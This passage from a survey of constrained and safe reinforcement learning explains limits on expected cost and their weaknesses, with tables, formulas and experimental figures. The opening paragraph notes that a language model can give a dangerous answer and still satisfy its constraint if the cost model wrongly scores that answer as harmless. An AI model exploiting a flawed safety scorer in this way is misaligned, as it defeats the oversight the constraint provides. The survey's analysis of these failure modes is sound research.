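Primal-dual training suits language models better than turbines. Its main weakness is that the agent breaks the limit while the multiplier adjusts. A language model's harmful answer hurts nobody if only the scoring models process it, so the developers can concentrate on the finished policy. But the limit still depends on the cost model. If that model scores a dangerous answer as harmless, the language model can give the answer and still satisfy the constraint.

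In 2025, Ji and others from the same group extended the method in *Safe RLHF-V* to models that take images as well as text. A related project, *SafeVLA*, applied constrained learning to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, where unsafe behaviour can again cause physical damage.

Constraints cannot yet be called standard in language-model training. Bista's textbook covers human feedback and reasoning models in a later part than safe reinforcement learning, and its recommended reading path for people interested in language models skips the safety chapter.

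## Objections to expected-cost constraints and the return of risk measures, 2018 to 2026

Very different policies can satisfy the same limit on expected total cost. Suppose the limit is 1 per episode. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode meets the limit, but so does a policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one, because both average 1.

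The best policy under an expected-cost limit may be careful in most episodes and reckless in a few. If the limit is 1 per episode, a careful policy earns 50 at no cost, and a reckless one earns 150 at a cost of 100, then the best mixture is reckless in 1% of episodes and earns 51 on average. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, object to this kind of solution, which combines rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time.

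Averaging over time causes a similar problem within a single episode. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) point out that a car has to keep its distance at every moment, because a collision takes only one time step. Discounting makes this worse. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the same limit on the long-run average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that incurs no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 on every later step has a discounted cost of only about 0.66, although its long-run average cost is 1 per step.

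The strength of this objection depends on what the cost measures. If each unit is one broken vase, the erratic policy breaks as many vases on average as the steady one. The objection is much stronger when 100 units of cost in one episode mean the loss of the only machine.

Critics also object that the limit usually applies to the finished policy, not to the agent's behavior during training. They add that somebody has to choose the cost signal and the limit, often before knowing how much a stricter limit would reduce the reward.

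Most of the proposed remedies limit some other quantity than the average. Several of these quantities separate the steady policy from the erratic one:

| Quantity | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of a total above 1 | 0% | 1% |
| Average total in the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| Expected excess over 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Highest possible total | 1 | 100 |

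### Limits at every step

The most direct remedy is to require, with certainty, that

$$c(s_t,a_t) \le d \quad\text{for every step } t$$

Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for cost limits that must hold with certainty at every step. They describe such limits as among the most common in real applications and among the hardest to enforce. A limit on the expected cost at each step is weaker, because it allows rare but large costs. A policy with a 1% chance of a cost of 100 at the fifth step, and no cost there otherwise, has an expected cost of 1 at that step.

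In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues wanted to control machines such as data-centre cooling units, whose temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed thresholds. They considered CPO unsuitable because it satisfies constraints only in expectation. They instead proposed a safety layer, a short calculation that corrects each action before the machine carries it out.

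The layer needs a prediction of how an action $a$ will change the measured quantity $\bar c$, such as a temperature. A small neural network $g$, trained beforehand on recorded steps, supplies the sensitivity to the action:

$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^{\top}a$$

If the predicted value exceeds the limit $d$, the layer makes the smallest correction that brings it back:

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a-d}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right\}$$

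For example, suppose a ball is at 0.85 and must not pass 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves it by 0.1 before the next decision. The policy proposes a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. Then $\lambda = 0.05/0.01 = 5$, and the layer reduces the velocity to 0.5, so the ball reaches only 0.9. This $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer recalculates it at every step instead of learning one value for the whole task. The formula assumes at most one limit matters at a time.

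Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship between walls. They counted violations in an evaluation episode after each training episode. The agent with the layer had none in any of ten runs per task. They also tried penalising the agent for coming near a wall, using six different margins, but with every margin a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned a good policy, because the others kept hitting walls before they reached the target.

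The record is slightly weaker than it sounds because the training data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, some of which could end at a boundary. Dalal and colleagues treat ending there as equivalent to a backup controller taking over at a conservative threshold, which is reasonable if such a controller exists.

The layer also checks only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues justify this by restricting it to systems whose actions have fairly short-term consequences, which excludes the gas turbine. Suppose the turbine's humming must not exceed 7. With fuel at 0.8 and humming at 4, raising the fuel would bring the humming to 6.8, so the action passes a one-step check. At the next step, the humming reaches 10.9 even if the fuel is cut. The layer's formula also predicts no change when the action is zero, although a spaceship with its engines off keeps drifting. A margin before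 each wall made up for this in the experiments, but a designer has to know how large the margin must be.

### A budget the agent can see

Sometimes the total matters and not the individual step, but the total has to stay within its limit on every run:

$$\Pr\left(\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\right)=1$$

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce this by adding the remaining budget $z$ to the state. The budget starts at the limit, and each cost reduces it:

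$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

Dividing the remaining budget $z$ by the discount factor at each step accounts for later costs counting less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an untouched budget of 1 grows to about 2.7 after 100 steps. Since costs are never negative, a run stays within its limit exactly when $z$ never drops below zero. In the ideal version, the agent receives its normal reward while $z$ is at least zero and a reward of minus infinity once $z$ drops below zero. This removes the separate constraint, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on the new problem.

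Coraluppi and Marcus's 1998 controller also had to track the remaining budget, because a robot with five units left should behave differently from a robot with none, even in the same place. Storing the budget made Geibel's tables much larger in 2006, but neural networks, which don't need a separate entry for each budget, seem to have removed most of that difficulty.

Sootla and colleagues report that their agents can outperform leading alternatives when satisfying the constraint is especially important. According to the comparison by Wachi and colleagues, their guarantee covers the finished policy but not the training. The guarantee also requires that some policy can always stay within the budget. If random disturbances give every policy even a tiny chance of exceeding the budget, the problem has no solution, much as no state meets Hans and colleagues' definition of safe under noise.

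### Limits on the worst cases

A designer who can't demand certainty can limit how often or how badly the total cost $C$ exceeds some level. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, did both in work that a journal published in 2018. A chance constraint limits the probability of a high total:

$$\Pr(C\ge\beta)\le\delta$$

With $\delta = 5\%$, the erratic policy passes at any level $\beta$ because it fails in only 1% of episodes. It would still pass if its failures cost 10,000 instead of 100. Heger's 1994 α-value had the same weakness.

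Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases, and it does respond to the size of the loss. For the worst fraction $\delta$ of episodes, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C)=\min_{\nu}\left\{\nu+\frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\right]\right\}$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost level that separates the worst episodes from the rest. For the worst 5% of the erratic policy's episodes, this level is 0, so the CVaR is 1/0.05 = 20. If each failure had a cost of 10,000, the CVaR would rise to 2,000.

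Chow and colleagues derive the gradient of the Lagrangian for either constraint, which measures how a small change in the policy would affect reward and risk together, and then use ordinary primal-dual training. The practical difficulty is that few episodes provide data on the worst outcomes. A batch of 100 episodes contains only about five in the worst 5%, and usually contains no examples of a disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

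Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected excess over a budget $b$ instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,C-b)\right]\le 0$$

A constraint on the average excess over the budget ignores costs below it, so low-cost episodes can't offset disastrous ones. If the average excess must be zero, the total cost can never exceed the budget, which is also what *Sauté RL* requires. In practice, the constraint allows a small average excess, so it limits how often and how far the agent exceeds the budget.

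The general framework, in which both the objective and the constraints can be utilities of the return, goes back to a 2006 paper by Kadota and colleagues. They studied when optimal policies exist, but the policies could depend on the agent's whole history, which made them impractical to learn. Moghimi and Ávila Pires replace the history with a running total of rewards and costs. Their agent also learns the whole distribution of future costs, because the average is not enough to determine how often the total exceeds the budget.

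They tested variants of the method on a task from Safety-Gymnasium in which a simulated car drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The cost budget was 25 per episode.

| Constraint | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, agent can't see its budget | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Expected cost, agent sees its budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
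| Expected cost, trained on many budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, trained on many budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess cost, trained on this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

These figures are good evidence for the main objection. All three agents with a limit on expected cost met it on average, yet each exceeded its budget in roughly a third of its episodes, often by a factor of two. Changing the constraint reduced this excess, while showing the agent its budget made no difference by itself. Among the agents trained on many budgets, the new constraint cut the average excess per episode from about 7.6 to 0.6 and the return by only 2%.

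The loss of return was larger for agents trained on one budget, where the excess-cost agent's return was 18% lower. On this task and budget, an agent with an ordinary expected-cost constraint had the highest return within the benchmark's limit. This contradicts Moghimi and Ávila Pires's argument that stricter constraints can improve performance even when the benchmark limits only the average. Across the whole benchmark, their method matched or beat the existing algorithms on all six speed-limited tasks and beat them on all 16 navigation tasks. They acknowledge that part of that advantage probably comes from learning the distribution of costs.

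The method also helps in choosing the limit, because the agent trains on budgets between 0 and 30. Its owner can set the budget afterwards and see how much return each extra unit adds. In a harder driving task, a version with separate budgets for three kinds of damage earned a return of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while the version with a single budget earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. Somebody still has to define the costs, but no longer has to guess before training how much reward a unit of cost is worth.

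### Exponential utility in a new role

Vivek Borkar, who had shown in 2001 that agents could learn exponential utility without a model, returned to it in 2026 with Lin and Moothedath. Their agent has to stay within a set of safe states. Write $p(s,a)$ for the probability that the next state is safe. The chance of surviving many steps is a product of such probabilities, and a product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms. The long-run survival rate is therefore

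$$\lambda=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log\Pr(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps})=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log\mathbb{E}^*\left[\exp\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\log p(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}^*$ averages over a modified process with the unsafe moves removed and the other probabilities scaled up to compensate. This has the form of Howard and Matheson's 1972 objective, but nobody has to choose a risk parameter. An agent that stays safe with probability 99% at each step has $\lambda \approx -0.01$ and about a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps. A perfectly safe agent has $\lambda = 0$.

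An emergency controller maximises $\lambda$ against the worst behaviour of a regular controller, which is a minimax problem. The regular controller minimises the average task cost of a process that stays safe. Safety therefore takes priority over performance, much as in the ranked objectives of Gabor and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's learning converges. If some emergency policy can keep the system safe whatever the regular controller does, the limiting policy always keeps the system in the safe set. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration or policies trained for a finite time.

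The experiments consisted of 100 training runs on each of two small problems, a five-by-five grid with three dangerous cells and a simplified version of the car task with 169 safe states. The method's finished policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and usually reached the goal, while two competing methods violated the constraint often. The test was easy because the emergency controller had a "Shield" mode that by design blocked every move into danger, so the agent only had to learn to switch it on. The comparison was still fair, since the competing methods had the same mode available. The car task also did not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

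Other researchers have kept risk measures in the objective and used no constraint. Su (2025), in *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, develops Q-learning for exponential utility and for entropic value at risk, a related measure in which the user sets a confidence level instead of the exponential's parameter. Su uses undiscounted total reward and proves that, under suitable conditions, an optimal policy can then be stationary and deterministic. This avoids the 1976 result in which discounting made a risk-averse agent less cautious over time.

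### Keeping limits while the agent learns

Two papers from 2026 keep the limit on expected or average cost but try to make it hold during learning. Yu and colleagues consider an agent that runs continuously and must keep its long-run average cost below $d$. They give it a running debt, which rises when a step costs more than $d$ and falls when it costs less, and they adjust the reward by the change in a penalty $\Phi$ on that debt:

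$$z_{t+1}=z_t+c(s_t,a_t)-d,\qquad \tilde r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+\Phi(z_t)-\Phi(z_{t+1})$$

The penalty is zero when the debt is zero or negative. Above zero, it grows quadratically at first and then linearly, so the added penalty per unit of cost rises with the debt up to a ceiling. A Lagrange multiplier behaves similarly, but changing it changes the reward function and makes the agent's old value estimates partly wrong. With this penalty, the reward function stays fixed and only the state changes. The ceiling also avoids the infinite penalty of *Sauté RL*, which would invalidate the mathematical analysis.

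Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the accumulated violation after $T$ steps grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The best earlier algorithms that were fast enough to run had bounds of order $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the two bounds after a million steps are 1,000 and 10,000. In ten runs of 32,000 steps on a small artificial problem, the new algorithm's accumulated violation levelled off, while that of one earlier algorithm kept growing at a constant rate.

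This is an improvement for learning, but it does not answer the main objection. The accumulated violation is a net figure, so a hundred low-cost steps can cancel one high-cost step. The method is therefore much better suited to a transmitter that has to keep its average delay low than to a car that has to avoid collisions.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes on the harder requirement that expected cost stay within the limit in every learning episode. Its algorithm draws $M$ possible models of the environment, $f^1,\dots,f^M$, and accepts a policy $\pi$ only if its expected cost $J_c$ is low enough in all of them:

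$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M$$

The margin $\Delta$ covers the gap between the true environment and the closest sampled model. Bagnell and Schneider had only averaged over their sampled helicopter models, so good flights in some could outweigh a crash in another.

Exploration is also a constraint, so each policy must visit states and actions the agent is still uncertain about, until the agent could learn little more from any safe policy. The agent then drops this requirement and keeps the best safe policy.

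With high probability, every policy the algorithm tries stays within the limit, if the designer can supply a policy that is safe in all initially plausible models. The number of samples the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, although far fewer were enough in practice. On two simulated balancing tasks, the agent stayed within its limit throughout training, while a version that relied on the average model did not.

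The strongest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive round a pile of tyres to reach a goal. The algorithm sent it commands 60 times a second, and the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Starting from a policy trained on recorded drives, the car improved its reward and stayed within its cost limit in all three runs. Three runs are few, and this version used neural networks that the proof doesn't cover, but very little work on constraints has involved learning on a physical machine.

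### Turning strict limits into ordinary ones

Defenders of the standard form reply that it is more flexible than its critics suggest. With a suitable cost signal and a suitable state, a limit on an expected total can express many stricter demands. Wachi and colleagues worked out several conversions:

| Original limit | Converted limit | What the conversion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time in unsafe states | Expected total cost | A cost of 1 in every unsafe state |
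| Expected total cost | Expected cost at each step | Step limits that depend on how much the policy expects to have spent |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | Expected number of unsafe steps | No extra information, but the new limit is stricter |
| Total cost on every run | Cost at each step on every run | A step limit equal to the remaining budget |

A limit on the probability of any unsafe step can be enforced by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, because the probability can't exceed the expected number. The resulting constraint can be very strict. If a robot has a 1% chance of getting stuck in an unsafe area for 50 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. A designer who would tolerate a 5% chance of entering the area would set the limit at 0.05 and therefore reject this robot. Geibel and Wysotzki had avoided the problem by ending the run at the first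 failure.

Wachi and colleagues conclude that limits at each step are the more general form, since limits on totals convert into them. This is correct, but a designer can't write down the converted limits in advance, because they depend on the agent's own past or on the policy it is still looking for. Wachi and colleagues also give no conversion between limits on averages and limits that hold on every run.

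Adding the cost so far to the state closes much of that gap. The designer can assign a cost of 1 at the end of any run whose total exceeded the budget, and no other cost. The expected cost is then the probability of exceeding the budget, so a chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit on expected cost, and a limit of zero requires every run to stay within budget. CVaR can be handled similarly. For a fixed level $\nu$, it depends only on the expected excess of the total over $\nu$, which can be assigned as a final cost, so the designer only has to search over one extra number, $\nu$. On this view, the erratic policy results from a badly chosen cost rather than a flaw in the framework.

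That reply is largely correct mathematically, and it explains why most of the new methods still use Lagrange multipliers and constrained optimisation. It is weaker as practical advice, because the usual multiplier can never fall when the limit is zero and costs are never negative. One early accident then permanently raises the penalty on risk. Moghimi and Ávila Pires introduced their tolerance partly for this reason.

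Expected totals have the best-developed theory and by far the most software, but they aren't necessarily easier to optimise. Wachi and colleagues consider limits at each step easier to handle than limits on totals, both in theory and in experiments. A limit at each step gives the agent feedback as soon as it does something wrong. If the only safety signal is a 1 at the end of one run in 10,000, the agent has almost nothing to learn from, even if the problem fits the standard form.
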